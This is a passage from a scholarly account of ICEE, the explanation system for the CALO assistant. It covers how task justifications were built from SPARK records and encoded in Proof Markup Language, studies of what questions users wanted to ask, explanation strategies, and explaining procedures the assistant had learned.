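McGuinness and colleagues write that a task system can be linked to ICEE if it provides access to the introspective predicates, and that ICEE can then "fully explain" the supported types of question. This requires a lot of the task system. If it exposed its current step but kept no record of alternatives, ICEE could answer "What are you doing?" but not "Why didn't you use the regular supplier?" Glass also emphasised the information a system must provide to count as "explainable".

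A wrapper added later can't always supply this information. *Introspective Self-Explanation in Analytical Agents* argues that explanations are limited because they are typically an afterthought in system design. It says meaningful explanation requires introspection, which requires the agent to explicitly represent its tasks, the methods it uses for them, and the knowledge those methods use and create. SPARK suited ICEE because it already stored goals and procedures in this form. If a program's purchasing method were spread through ordinary code, developers would have to redesign the program or write a separate description of what it did, which could be wrong.

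SPARK's records covered only part of CALO's behaviour. Suppose GetQuotes calls a learned component that ranks vendors, then contacts the top three. SPARK could expose the call and the three names that came back, but not the reason for the ranking. ICEE would need another explainer to explain the ranking, and the component would have to expose its own workings.

For the parts that SPARK exposed, ICEE read the same goals and conditions that SPARK used to choose its next step. An explanation based on these is more likely to be faithful than one that a separate program invents after seeing only the result. But if the wrapper matched an intention with the wrong procedure instance, the user would get a false explanation even if every later stage worked correctly, and nothing on the screen would suggest a fault. McGuinness and colleagues don't report testing how accurate or complete the database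 was.

Some reasons for the assistant's actions may never have been stored in it. BuyLaptop requires three quotes, so ICEE can explain that the assistant is waiting for a third because the procedure requires it. The procedure's author may have required three rather than two because of a company rule against favouring one supplier, but the assistant can carry out the purchase without knowing that rule. Unless the author recorded the reason, ICEE can at most tell the user who wrote the procedure, so that the user can ask them.

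## How a record became a justification

ICEE's snapshot of SPARK was a collection of separate facts, such as the two quotes that had arrived and the procedure that had led to GetQuotes. To answer "Why are you doing GetQuotes?", ICEE's justification generator arranged the relevant facts as reasons in a proof-like structure whose conclusion was that the agent was executing the task.

### Three supports for one conclusion

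McGuinness and colleagues support this conclusion, for any task T, with three premises:

- *Relevance*: T serves a high-level goal that the user knows about and accepts.
- *Applicability*: whatever had to be true for T to start was true when it started. This can include the conditions that led the agent to prefer T to an alternative.
- *Termination*: at least one condition necessary for ending T is still unmet.

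They define the three in words. A simplified notation makes the structure easier to see. Let *s* be the time at which T started and *n* the time of the user's question, and read ∧ as "and" and ¬ as "not". The conclusion is Executing(T, *n*), and its supports are:

1. Relevance: Furthers(T, G) ∧ Accepts(User, G), for some goal G.
2. Applicability: Holds(c, *s*), for every starting condition c of T.
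3. Termination: ¬Holds(e, *n*), for at least one necessary ending condition e of T.

Relevance and applicability can fail separately, and the user would respond differently in each case. Suppose the user buys a laptop in a shop at lunchtime while the assistant is still collecting quotes. GetQuotes met its starting conditions that morning, but it no longer serves anything the user wants, so the user should cancel it. If the user still wants the laptop but the assistant started without a specification, the user should supply one. A single list of reasons would make it harder to tell these cases apart.

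The word "necessary" matters in the definition of termination. Suppose GetQuotes could end either when three quotes arrived or when a week had passed. Having only two quotes would not show that the task was unfinished, because the week might be over. The necessary condition would be that at least one of these had happened, so the justification would have to show that neither had.

The supports don't strictly prove that the agent is executing T, because they could also hold for a useful, unfinished task that the agent had started properly and then suspended. But the user who asks why GetQuotes is running already knows that it is, and SPARK has listed it among its current intentions, so the proof format serves mainly to organise the reasons.

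### The laptop purchase with two quotes in

Suppose the user requests a laptop at 9:00 on Monday, GetQuotes starts at 9:05, and the user asks about it at 14:00. The table gives the facts that a justification might contain. The times, prices and sources are invented.

| Support | Fact | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The user wants a laptop | The user's request, 9:00 |
| Relevance | BuyLaptop-1 is carrying out that request | SPARK's intentions |
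| Relevance | GetQuotes is the first step of BuyLaptop | Procedure library; the purchasing office wrote the procedure |
| Applicability | GetQuotes needs a specification before it can start | Procedure library |
| Applicability | The assistant had a specification at 9:05 | The user's request; SPARK's execution record |
| Termination | GetQuotes needs three quotes, each from a different source, before it can end | Procedure library |
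| Termination | Vendor A has quoted $1,450 | Vendor A's email, 10:10 |
| Termination | Vendor B has quoted $1,520 | Vendor B's web page, 11:40 |
| Termination | No other quote has arrived | No third quote in the task state database at 14:00 |

For relevance, the first three facts link GetQuotes to the purchase. Because the user requested the laptop, the system can also infer that the user accepts the goal:

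Furthers(GetQuotes-1, NewLaptop) ∧ Accepts(User, NewLaptop)

Applicability needs only the specification, which the assistant had when the task started:

Holds(SpecificationSupplied, Monday 9:05)

For termination, the two quotes come from different vendors, but there are fewer than three of them. One unmet condition is enough:

¬Holds(ThreeQuotesReceived, Monday 14:00)

Together these give the conclusion Executing(GetQuotes-1, Monday 14:00). In plain English, the assistant is collecting quotes because the user wants a laptop, it had the specification it needed to start, and it is still waiting for a third quote.

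The last row of the table is the least reliable because it depends on treating an event with no record as one that has not happened. Logicians call this a closed-world assumption. If a third vendor's quote had gone to a spam folder, the database would still contain two quotes and the assistant would give the user a false reason for waiting.

### When the third quote arrives

At 10:00 on Tuesday, vendor C quotes $1,490. GetQuotes still serves the user's goal, and its starting conditions still held on Monday morning. However, both of its ending conditions are now met, so the termination support fails and ICEE can't justify the conclusion that the agent is executing GetQuotes. This is the right result, because SPARK has ended the task and moved on to GetApproval. The new task has its own justification:

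- Relevance: GetApproval is the second step of BuyLaptop, which still serves the user's request.
- Applicability: three quotes from different sources had arrived when GetApproval started.
- Termination: the approver has not signed the form.

On Monday the missing quote was the reason GetQuotes was still running. On Tuesday its arrival is part of the reason GetApproval could start.

If the third quote came from vendor A again, however, the assistant would have three quotes but only two sources, so GetQuotes would continue for a new reason. A user who knew only that the task was "in progress" would see no change, but the termination support would now show that a source was missing.

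The example also suggests which parts of a justification ICEE could safely reuse. Applicability concerns a fixed time in the past, so it can become wrong only if someone corrects the record. Relevance can change if the user cancels the purchase. Termination is the most likely to go out of date, because the agent is usually working to make it false.

### Proof Markup Language

ICEE encoded its justifications in Proof Markup Language (PML). Pinheiro da Silva, McGuinness and Fikes designed PML for programs that answer questions over the web (*A Proof Markup Language for Semantic Web Services*, 2004), so that a person or program receiving an answer from an unfamiliar service could examine how the service had reached it. PML uses the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard for describing things and their relationships in a form that programs can process.

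A PML proof consists of *node sets*. Each node set contains a statement, called its conclusion, and any number of *inference steps*, each a way of justifying it. An inference step records the rule applied, the program that applied it and the date. It also lists its *antecedents*, the node sets whose conclusions the rule used as premises. A reader can trace the whole proof by following the antecedents from one node set to the next. Every node set has its own web address, so parts of a proof can be on different computers.

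Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues illustrate this with the Wine Agent, a program that suggests wines for meals. One node set in its proof has the conclusion that a dish called TonysSpecialty is seafood. Its inference step has two antecedents: that crab is a kind of seafood, and that if crab is a kind of something, TonysSpecialty is one of those things too. Generalised modus ponens combines them, deriving "B" from "A" and "if A then B" after filling in any variables.

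In ICEE, the conclusion of the final node set is that the agent is executing the task, and its three antecedents are relevance, applicability and termination. Each of these has further facts beneath it that ICEE obtained by querying SPARK. The chain has to stop somewhere, and PML provides several ways to mark the end:

- A *direct assertion* is a statement taken from a named source. Vendor A's price could be one.
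- An *assumption* is a statement that the proof adopts without a source. A careful encoding could use one for the completeness of the list of quotes.
- A node set with no inference step is a goal that no program has yet proved.

A node set can hold several inference steps because there may be several ways to prove the same statement. In pure deduction this does little harm, since any sound proof establishes the conclusion. But a faithful explanation of an action would have to select the proof that matched what the assistant did. Suppose an email and a web page both give vendor A's price, but the assistant read only the email. Inference Web can collect the sources from every available proof of a statement, and that list would include the web page, which had no influence on the assistant.

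The 2004 version of PML had one vocabulary for proofs and another for provenance, while the version that ICEE used had three, for provenance, justification and trust. McGuinness and Pinheiro (2007) explain in *PML 2* that they divided the language partly to make it easier to maintain and reuse. According to TPTP's *Proof Markup Language*, a short outline of the format, the provenance vocabulary is used to record the properties of the entities involved, the justification vocabulary to record how conclusions follow, and the trust vocabulary to explain why someone believes a statement.

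In the laptop example, the provenance vocabulary would describe vendor A and its email. The justification vocabulary would connect the quote to the claim that only two quotes had arrived, and the trust vocabulary could record how much someone trusts vendor A. A program that needed only the list of sources could use the provenance vocabulary alone.

According to Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues (2008), proofs from theorem provers typically list only the derivations and the names of the rules. That is enough for debugging, but it doesn't identify who wrote the prover. The paper's example is a proof by the theorem prover SNARK. With provenance added, a reader could learn that SNARK produced each step and that Mark Stickel of SRI wrote the program.

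### Inference Web and a shared format

PML specifies how to store a justification, and Inference Web, the Stanford toolset built around it, helped people read one. Proofs could contain hundreds or thousands of node sets, so the toolset's browser had a "lens" that loaded only the node sets within a chosen number of steps from the statement of interest. The user could then move the lens to another statement.

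A second tool, the abstractor, combined small steps into larger ones. Reasoning programs often use very basic rules because these are efficient to implement, but people have little use for ten applications of modus ponens in a row. The abstractor might replace them with one step, such as "crab is a kind of seafood, so a crab dish is a seafood dish". In the laptop example, it could hide the step comparing two with three and still show that a quote is missing.

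The toolset could also omit the reasoning and just trace a conclusion back to its direct assertions and list their sources, along with stored details such as when they were last updated. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues built this because their users and reviewers consistently asked for simple ways to find the statements a conclusion depended on. Many CALO users likewise said they could not judge a result without knowing its sources.

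A shared format was particularly useful in CALO because its components came from many laboratories. CALO had, within one assistant, a problem that *Combinable Proof Fragments for the Web* (Pinheiro da Silva and McGuinness, 2003) had described among web services. Few services offered explanations, and the proofs behind those explanations could rarely move between applications, so the proofs were hard to combine.

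Suppose one component extracts a price from vendor A's email, a second deduces that the laptop meets the user's specification, and SPARK counts the result as a valid quote. If each component stores its reasons in its own format, the explanation of the purchase may stop where one component hands over to another. PML can represent the deduction as an antecedent of SPARK's count, and the extracted text as an antecedent of the deduction. The user can then ask why a quote counted and follow the answer through all three components.

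McGuinness and colleagues chose PML because CALO needed a way to share justifications between components, and because a range of reasoning and text-extraction systems already used it. Nobody had previously used PML or Inference Web to explain task execution or learning. ICEE demonstrated that the format could represent task execution, but there is less evidence that it could represent learning. In the later of their two 2007 papers, McGuinness and colleagues present a uniform encoding for deduction, task execution and learning, but they list additional support for learned procedures as work under way.

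A common format can't supply reasons that a component, such as the learned vendor ranker, doesn't expose. PML's category for unregistered rules lets a program record a conclusion without identifying how it reached it. A justification could therefore be complete in form without explaining the ranking.

### How earlier systems explained actions

ICEE's closest predecessors explained actions without these three supports. One was Debrief, which Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes as part of a simulated fighter pilot. The pilot ran on Soar, a problem-solving architecture based on a theory of human cognition. After a mission, a user could select an event, such as the pilot starting to use its weapons, and ask why it had happened. Debrief found the answer by experiment:

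1. It recalled the situation in which the pilot had made the decision.
2. It ran the decision again in a simulation disconnected from the outside world, to check that the pilot would choose the same action.
3. It removed features of the situation one at a time and reran the decision.
4. If the pilot chose a different action, Debrief recorded the missing feature as significant and noted the alternative.

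Debrief needed seven altered simulations to explain the use of weapons, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to identify which facts about it mattered. It stored the results, so it needed fewer simulations to explain similar decisions later. It could also report what the pilot might have done in slightly different circumstances, which in this case was to fly towards the enemy aircraft to reduce the distance.

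Debrief had to experiment because a Soar program cannot inspect its own rules. ICEE could get a procedure's conditions directly from SPARK, which is simpler and doesn't require rerunning the agent. But Debrief's method can find influences that nobody wrote down as conditions. If the assistant collected quotes because its regular supplier was too expensive, a similar experiment would remove that fact and check whether the assistant ordered from the supplier instead. ICEE could give this reason only if SPARK had recorded it.

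Johnson notes that Debrief's method might not detect that a decision depended on something being absent, unless the program represented the absence explicitly, for example with the value "unknown". Removing features one at a time can also miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same decision. For example, if the regular supplier is both too expensive and out of stock, the assistant still collects quotes when either fact alone is removed, so neither fact appears to matter.

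The other predecessor, by Schulman and Hayes-Roth (1988), explained the actions of BB1, a blackboard system. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (1987) describes BB1 as a way for a system to use several methods of reasoning to control its own actions. According to Lalanda's *Two complementary patterns to build multi-expert systems*, a *control plan* in this kind of blackboard system expresses how the system should behave. An explainer can therefore account for an action by showing how it fits the plan. CALO had no such plan, but ICEE instead needed explicit procedures with stated conditions.

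McGuinness and colleagues claim that earlier approaches generally neither dealt with termination nor separated relevance from applicability. The word "generally" matters because each idea had precedents. The goals that MYCIN displayed in answer to "Why?" were a form of relevance. Debrief used the term "applicability criteria" for the features that led to a decision. Its mission summaries also covered termination, reporting that the pilot had finished a manoeuvre or had not achieved a desired separation from the other aircraft.

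Debrief, however, reported these events after the mission. ICEE explained why a task was still running by citing an unmet ending condition, which a user needs to know halfway through a purchase. The separation of relevance from applicability is also less novel than it may appear, because a BDI procedure already specifies a goal, starting conditions and ending conditions, and the three supports correspond closely to these parts. ICEE's contribution was to turn that structure into an explanation of a single task in progress and to connect it with deduction and provenance. That narrower claim to novelty seems fair, judging by the systems that McGuinness and colleagues compare.

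### What a correct justification leaves open

Relevance depends on the user having accepted the goal, not on whether the goal is wise. The user may already have a suitable laptop, or the department may be about to issue new ones. In either case, GetQuotes still furthers the purchase, and the justification is just as strong.

Even a true statement about how a step helps can mislead. Lindner and Olz, who study explanations of robot plans, criticise a method that explains one action by its causal links to another. The method cannot distinguish actions that enable later ones from actions that require them, so it can produce odd explanations. Suppose the assistant has to open a temporary account with a vendor and close it afterwards. Opening the account makes it possible to close it, but nobody opens an account in order to close it. ICEE's relevance support avoids this mistake when it connects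 both steps to the purchase, but it doesn't show that either step was a good way to make the purchase.

Justifying an action by a procedure doesn't establish that the procedure is good. McGuinness and colleagues wanted users to trust that the assistant's task knowledge "reflects standard practice". But if BuyLaptop mistakenly required 30 quotes, the assistant could still justify GetQuotes after receiving 29. The termination support would show that the assistant was following the procedure, and the user would have to notice that the number was absurd. Knowing who wrote the procedure would help, especially if CALO had learned it itself.

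PML's checks concern form. An inference step is well formed if it has the right number of premises and its premises and conclusion fit the pattern of its rule. A direct assertion must also have at least one source. These checks could catch a missing premise or an unattributed price, but they would accept a wrong price from a named vendor. If vendor A's email lists a laptop at $1,450 when it costs $1,650, every later step can be correct and the assistant may still recommend the wrong machine. Someone could use the trust vocabulary to record doubts about vendor A, but they would first need a reason, such as an earlier wrong quote.

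## What users wanted to ask and how the system answered

A justification contains more than most users want to read. The one for GetQuotes has nine facts, but a user who asks about the task probably needs only one or two. ICEE selected facts according to the user's question, so its designers needed to know what people would ask. Their evidence came from interviews in which participants first thought of questions themselves and then rated a list of question types.

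### The questions users thought of

Before seeing any list, participants offered 34 questions that they would have liked to ask CALO. Glass and colleagues found that 16 of them (47%) were variants of just four:

- What are you doing now?
- Why did you do that?
- When will you finish?
- What sources did you use?

The answers to all four questions depend on when the user asks. The answer to "When will you finish?" is different when two quotes have arrived than when the approver has just gone on holiday, so nobody could write it in advance. The assistant has to consult a record of its own activity.

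"Why did you do that?" is harder to answer than "Why are you doing that?" Once GetQuotes has finished, the termination support no longer applies, and relevance and applicability have to describe the time when the task ran. If the user has since cancelled the purchase, an explainer that uses only current goals cannot explain why the quotes were collected. It needs the history that SPARK kept or a justification that ICEE saved at the time.

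The 47% is a rough figure because the 14 participants offered between two and three questions each on average, and one talkative person could have asked several of the 16 in the four groups. The other 18 fell outside those groups, so a system that answered only the common questions would have left just over half of the questions unanswered.

### The questions a manual could answer

Participants then rated nine types of question from a taxonomy by Silveira and colleagues. Five types averaged 3.0 or more on the five-point scale, and ordinary documentation could have answered the three highest-rated types. This is hard to reconcile with the questions participants had just come up with on their own, which mostly needed live information.

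The averages may also hide disagreement. A type of question would average 3.0 if seven people gave it the top rating and seven gave it the bottom one, or if all 14 found it moderately appealing. A designer would want to make a question type that divided users this way easy to ignore, since half of them would have no interest in it.

The two ways of asking probably explain some of the conflict. People who have to think of their own question tend to ask about an incident they remember, such as an order that stalled, while a list reminds them of routine needs, such as how to start a task. These participants had good reason to want basic instructions, because they had used a difficult prototype for about two weeks at most. With practice they would have needed fewer instructions, but experienced users can have as much reason as new ones to ask "Why did you do that?"

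A good manual might therefore have met some of the demand with much less effort than ICEE took, but it would have helped only those who opened it. Goel, Nandan and colleagues (2024) observe that few people read an AI agent's user guide in detail, and that most look for answers when they need them. In response, they built AskJill, a program that answers users' questions from the guide.

A manual for an assistant that learns can also become wrong. Suppose it states that CALO collects three quotes for every laptop, and a user then instructs CALO to order anything under $1,000 from the regular supplier. The correct answer to "How do I buy a laptop?" then depends on what this user's copy of CALO has learned, so CALO's current procedure library would be a better source than the manual. ICEE already had access to that library, so in principle it could answer both the questions that users rated highly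 and those they thought of themselves.

In later work, Goel, Sikka and colleagues used focus groups to collect questions about how an AI agent worked (*Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model*, 2022). They answered questions from a model of the agent's design, which specifies the agent's tasks and goals and the mechanisms and knowledge it uses. Like the CALO interviews, the focus groups let users raise questions that designers might not have predicted. But such a model describes what an agent does in general. A model of CALO's design could be used to explain why purchases need three quotes, but not to tell the user which quote is missing without a record of that purchase.

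### Too little detail and too much

In the interviews, participants also complained about how much detail CALO gave them. Sometimes it displayed only "Not Okay", and at other times it showed them too much status text.

A user who sees "Not Okay" knows that something has gone wrong but can't tell whether to wait, try again or correct a mistake. The status text may include the cause, but the user has to find it among reports of steps that worked. A more useful message would be one sentence that the user can act on, such as "GetApproval has stopped because the form doesn't name an approver."

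No single level of detail would have satisfied both complaints, because the right level depends on why the user is asking. Suppose someone wants to know what information the assistant used to choose laptops. A short answer might list price, memory and processor speed, which is enough for a user who is just curious about the process. A user whose preferred model is missing from the results also needs to know the limits, such as a price below $1,600, because that model may have been excluded for costing $1,750.

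### Seven types of question

McGuinness and colleagues (2007) note that researchers had done relatively little to list and organise the questions an explanation system should be able to answer. They say their categories of questions helped drive the work on ICEE.

The main ICEE papers name seven types of question about tasks. The table applies them to the laptop purchase and shows which of the three families of introspective predicates each answer would mostly need.

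| Type | Example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why are you getting quotes? | Procedure and execution |
| Status | How far have you got? | Execution |
| History | Which steps have you finished? | Execution |
| Plans | What will you do after the third quote arrives? | Projection |
| Order | Why do the quotes come before the approval? | Procedure |
| Time | When did you start, and when will you finish? | Execution for the start, projection for the finish |
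| Provenance | Who requested this task, and where did the procedure come from? | Procedure and execution |

The users' four common questions fit into this scheme. "What are you doing now?" is about status, and ICEE could answer it before the user asked by displaying current tasks and subtasks. "Why did you do that?" is about both motivation and history, "When will you finish?" is about time, and "What sources did you use?" is about provenance.

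ICEE was less suited to the types of question that users rated highest. Unlike a manual, it explained only what the assistant was doing, not what the user could do. A user who asks how to register for a conference may not have given CALO a task yet, in which case there is no execution to explain. ICEE could have retrieved the registration procedure, but its task justifications always concerned a task in progress.

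### Several answers to one question

Each type of question had one or more *explanation strategies*, which McGuinness and colleagues define as methods for retrieving information from a justification, selecting what is relevant to the request and presenting it to the user. They name several strategies and illustrate one, revealing the task hierarchy, with a sentence template with blanks for the names of the main task and the subtask.

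Here is how each strategy might answer "Why are you doing GetQuotes?" when two quotes have arrived. The wording is invented, although the first answer follows their pattern:

- *Task hierarchy*: "I am trying to buy a laptop, and getting quotes is one subgoal."
- *Task abstraction*: "I am preparing your laptop order."
- *Preconditions*: "You gave me a specification, so I could start asking for prices."
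- *Termination conditions*: "I have two quotes and need three."
- *Task dependencies*: "I can't ask for approval until I have three quotes."
- *Provenance*: "The purchasing office's procedure requires quotes."

All six answers are true, and the same records support them. They differ because "why" is ambiguous. The user may want to know what the quotes are for, why the assistant is still collecting them, or whose rule it is following. A user who chooses a question from a menu can't add a phrase or use a tone of voice to clarify which one they mean, so ICEE has to guess.

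The explanation dispatcher made this choice using a model of the user and the context, including the system's status and past interactions. For example, if the user had already seen the task hierarchy and asked the same question again, the dispatcher should try showing the termination conditions instead.

Researchers on expert systems had reached a similar design more than a decade earlier. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) argue that an explainer needs several strategies for each question, partly because users may not understand the first answer. They describe a system built on the Explainable Expert Systems framework, a set of tools for building expert systems that can explain themselves. The system plans each explanation. Given a goal, such as persuading the user to do something, it finds strategies that could achieve the goal and selects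 one based on a user model and the conversation so far. That strategy may set further goals, and the system continues planning until it has reduced each goal to a simple act of informing or recommending.

Their example comes from a program that advises people on improving code in the language Lisp. It wants the user to replace the command SETQ with SETF, both of which store a value:

1. It recommends the replacement and sets itself the goal of persuading the user.
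2. It chooses to appeal to an aim that the user shares, making the code easier to maintain.
3. Of the many differences between the commands, it selects the one that matters for this aim. SETQ works only with simple variables, while SETF works with any "generalized variable".
4. The user model indicates that this user doesn't know the term "generalized variable", so the program adds a definition.

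The fourth step required a model of what the user knew, but ICEE's user model covered only the user's preferences. It could in principle have recorded that a new employee liked short answers, but not that they had never heard of the purchasing office. As a result, the same sentence about purchasing rules might have satisfied a long-serving colleague but puzzled the new employee.

Moore and Paris also warn against templates and text written in advance, because nobody can guarantee that the text will still match the program's behaviour as the program changes. In an assistant that learns, such text would go out of date as a manual would. ICEE's sentence pattern is safer because it takes the task names from the current justification. But its fixed wording still implies that one task is a subgoal of the other, so the strategy has to check that the justification supports this.

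### Suggesting the next question

Participants did not expect a computer to be able to answer questions like theirs, which fits one reason Gilbert suggested for why people seldom asked for explanations. CALO therefore had to suggest the questions.

People ask human advisers for explanations much more freely than they ask computers. Moore and Paris cite studies of real advisory conversations, in which people often failed to understand an explanation and frequently asked follow-up questions. This suggests that people asked computers few questions partly because they expected little from them, and that users might ask more once they saw that the system could answer.

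After each explanation, ICEE suggested questions that the user could ask next, depending on the context. After explaining why it was doing a subtask, for example, it might offer these:

- Why is the assistant doing the larger task?
- Why hasn't it completed the subtask yet?
- Why is the subtask part of the larger task?
- When will it finish the subtask?
- What sources did it use?

The last two were among the four questions users thought of most often. This agreement is weaker evidence for the design than it may seem, because interview feedback guided the choice of follow-up questions.

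According to McGuinness and colleagues, users could ask follow-up questions to get more detail, to clarify the explanation or, in effect, to have ICEE answer the original question with a different strategy. The last kind let users correct ICEE when it had guessed wrong about what they meant by "why".

Giving one answer and suggesting follow-up questions can work better than giving every answer at once. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the users who ask why the assistant is getting quotes want to know the purpose, 30% want to know what is causing the delay, and 20% want to know whose rule it is. If each answer takes one sentence, giving all three makes everyone read three sentences. If the explainer gives the purpose first and suggests the other two questions, half the users read one sentence and half read two, an average of 1.5. But half of them have to make a second request, and some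 may not bother, particularly if they doubt that the answer will help.

Suggesting follow-up questions also avoids the difficult problem of interpreting what the user asks. The system that Moore and Paris describe interpreted each follow-up question by reasoning about the explanations it had already given. In ICEE, the user could instead select a suggested question whose meaning was already defined in the program.

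The disadvantage of a fixed menu is that people tend to choose from what they see. A user who wondered why the assistant hadn't used the regular supplier might settle for asking when it would finish, because that question was on the screen. If developers counted which questions users selected, they might conclude that nobody cared about suppliers. Moore and Paris list extensibility among their requirements because designers can't foresee every type of question, and with a fixed menu they may not find out which ones they missed.

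### A conversation about the laptop

By 14:00 on Monday, two of the three quotes have arrived. ICEE's display lists the laptop purchase with GetQuotes beneath it. The user asks why the assistant is doing GetQuotes. ICEE selects the task hierarchy and, using the relevance part of the justification, answers that getting quotes is one step in buying the laptop. The user already knew that and wants to know why the purchase is taking so long.

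One of the suggested follow-up questions is why the assistant has not completed GetQuotes. When the user selects it, ICEE switches to the termination conditions and answers that two quotes have arrived but the procedure requires three, each from a different source.

The user then asks when GetQuotes will finish. ICEE has no record of future events, so the faithful answer is that the task will finish when a third vendor replies with a quote. Records of earlier purchases could support an estimate, but it should account for how long the task has already run. Suppose five earlier runs of GetQuotes took one, two, two, four and six days. On Monday afternoon, two days is a reasonable guess. If the third quote has still not arrived on Thursday morning, three days after the task began, only the four-day and six-day runs are relevant. A better estimate would then be "probably one to three more days",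 although two runs are weak evidence.

Back on Monday, the user finally asks what sources the assistant has used. ICEE answers that one price came from an email vendor A sent that morning and the other from a page on vendor B's website. If the provenance record shows that the page is two years old, the user has a reason to ask vendor B for a current price before anyone approves the order.

The first three answers were correct, but none would have revealed this problem. A user who stopped after the first would have learned only that the assistant was following its procedure. So it matters which follow-up questions ICEE suggests, and in what order. Listing the question about sources first might lead more users to check the sources, but it would also delay users who only want to know about progress.

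### What the team had built by 2007

By 2007, the team had built initial versions of all of ICEE's main components but had given it only a limited number of strategies, so the published categories and strategies describe more than the running software could do. McGuinness and colleagues show an example interface with a list of current tasks, an explanation of why the assistant was doing one subtask, and three suggested follow-up questions.

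User modelling was still basic. The team was investigating ways to learn about users from their interactions and through machine learning. If someone always asked about sources after seeing a price, a system with such a model might include the sources in its first answer. But if a user stopped asking about sources because the answers were too long, the model might wrongly classify them as no longer interested in where the prices came from.

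Users could not yet switch between a summary of the assistant's activity and an explanation of a single task. Earlier researchers had worked on summarising an agent's entire plan, while ICEE justified individual choices. McGuinness and colleagues call combining the two a promising area for future work. The combination would have addressed the complaint about floods of status text more directly than follow-up questions alone, since a user could start with "the laptop order is waiting for one quote" and open the details of one step.

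They also list explaining conflicts and failures as a focus of current and future work. This was an important gap, because users most obviously wanted help when CALO told them "Not Okay". The three supports for a task in progress do not cover such cases well. Suppose GetApproval cannot continue because the form names no approver. The task still serves the purchase, its starting conditions held when it began, and the approver's signature is still missing. All three statements would also be true if the form were just waiting for a manager to sign it. If SPARK keeps the failed task among its intentions, ICEE could tell the user that the assistant is waiting for a signature, though none will arrive. If SPARK drops the task, the assistant is no longer executing it, so the justification's conclusion is false. Either way, ICEE needs a record of what failed and a strategy that presents the failure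 first.

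## Explaining what the assistant had learned

Someone who writes a purchasing procedure knows its steps and can tell colleagues when they change. But when CALO learned, the procedure or preference behind an action could change without anyone writing down the new one or announcing the change. The user might not even have realised that they were teaching CALO.

Such a change is easier to explain when the assistant has learned a procedure than when it has learned a statistical model. A learned procedure has steps and conditions, so an explainer can treat it much like one written by a person and add where it came from. A statistical model, such as one that sorts email into folders, consists of numerical weights that the software calculates from past examples. Each example affects many weights and each decision uses many of them, so there may be no single lesson to show the user.

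### Procedures learned from instruction or demonstration

An assistant can learn a procedure from *instruction*, in which the user describes what to do, or from *demonstration*, in which the user does the task and the software generalises from their actions. If it learned from an instruction, it can quote that instruction to explain what it did. For example, if the user once typed "pay conference fees by card when they are under $100", CALO could cite that sentence and its date to explain why it paid a $60 fee by card.

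When CALO learns a procedure from a demonstration, it has to infer details that the user never stated. Suppose the user shows it how to find a colleague's phone number by opening the staff directory, searching for "Nigel Park" and copying the number from the first result. CALO has to work out that the name will change from one lookup to the next but the directory will not. It also has to infer whether the user opened the first result because it was first, because it was the only one, or because that Nigel Park works in the right department. Whichever reason it chooses becomes part of the procedure.

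The provenance of a learned procedure has to include the teacher, the lesson, the general steps that the software derived from the lesson, and any later changes. Chari and colleagues likewise argue that an explanation should include both a system's knowledge and the methods it used to obtain that knowledge.

An explainer also needs the old versions of what the agent learned, because an explanation based on the current version may give a false reason for an earlier result. Each run should link to the version the agent used. By comparing versions, an explainer could answer "Why did you do it differently this time?", which none of ICEE's seven question types quite covers.

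### A wrong phone number

The following case is invented. On 3 March the user gives the demonstration with Nigel Park, and CALO derives a procedure called FindPhone. On 10 March the user tells CALO to return a mobile number whenever the directory lists one. On 20 March the user asks for Kim Lee's number, dials the one CALO returns and reaches a stranger.

The wrong number doesn't reveal its own cause, and CALO's users tended to blame bad reasoning for what was often bad data. A trace of the lookup would contain the search, its results, the directory entry that CALO read, the version of FindPhone and the lessons behind that version. It could separate these causes:

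| What went wrong | What the trace would show | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The directory is out of date | CALO opened the right Kim Lee's entry, which nobody had updated for two years | Correct the entry or teach CALO another source |
| CALO chose the wrong person | The search returned two people called Kim Lee, and CALO opened the first | Teach CALO to check the department |
| The new instruction backfired | The entry lists a disused mobile and a working desk phone, and the 10 March version chose the mobile | Withdraw or narrow the instruction |

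If the directory is out of date, FindPhone did exactly what the user taught it. If CALO chose the wrong Kim Lee, the directory is accurate, and replacing it would not prevent the mistake. The trace would also show that the search for Nigel Park had returned only one person, so the demonstration could not have taught CALO how to choose between two.

McGuinness and colleagues want agents to show that their processes are correct and their information is "accurate and current". The trace lets the user check each separately. With the disused mobile, both the process and the information are at fault, and the user may have forgotten giving the instruction. Without the record of changes, CALO would seem to have got worse at finding phone numbers for no reason.

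Other failures are harder to classify. Suppose someone redesigns the directory and puts a fax number on the line where the phone number used to be. The page is accurate, and FindPhone was correct when the user taught it. To explain the error, CALO would need copies of the page from before and after the redesign, which it might not keep for a routine lookup.

### What the team had built for learned procedures

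By 2007, the team had specified the predicates for a procedure's origin, but the phone example would need more. McGuinness and colleagues still listed further support for learned procedures as current and future work. This support was to cover learning by both instruction and demonstration, including updates to procedures the assistant already had. Their worked example, a laptop purchase, doesn't depend on learning.

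The unified framework that Glass and colleagues described in August 2008 would suit FindPhone, because one justification could connect CALO's search to the lesson in which CALO learned to run it. Besides representing what it has learned, an assistant has to explain it in a way users understand and let them correct anything it has learned wrongly.

### Three explanations of an email sorter

A group at Oregon State University that included Simone Stumpf, Margaret Burnett and Thomas Dietterich tested both of these on software that sorts email. *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, January 2007) reported the first study. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) added two experiments that fed participants' corrections back into the software. Both papers credit Intel, the National Science Foundation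 and a DARPA grant and contract, but neither names CALO, so it is unclear from them whether the project paid for the work. The 2009 paper cites the CALO interviews as evidence that transparency helps establish trust in adaptive agents.

The 13 participants in the first study were students without a background in computer science. They worked through printed emails from a set of 122 that an employee of the energy company Enron had filed in four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Each printout showed a program's predicted folder and an explanation of the prediction. Participants corrected the folder if they disagreed, and used pens to suggest improvements to the program. The researchers chose paper because people criticise a product more freely when it looks unfinished.

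Every participant saw three kinds of explanation:

- *Rules*: the rule that had sorted the message, such as "put the email in Resume if it's from" a particular colleague.
- *Keywords*: up to five words in the message that counted most towards the folder, and up to five that counted most against it.
- *Similar message*: the earlier message that had most raised the folder's score, usually the one most like the new message.

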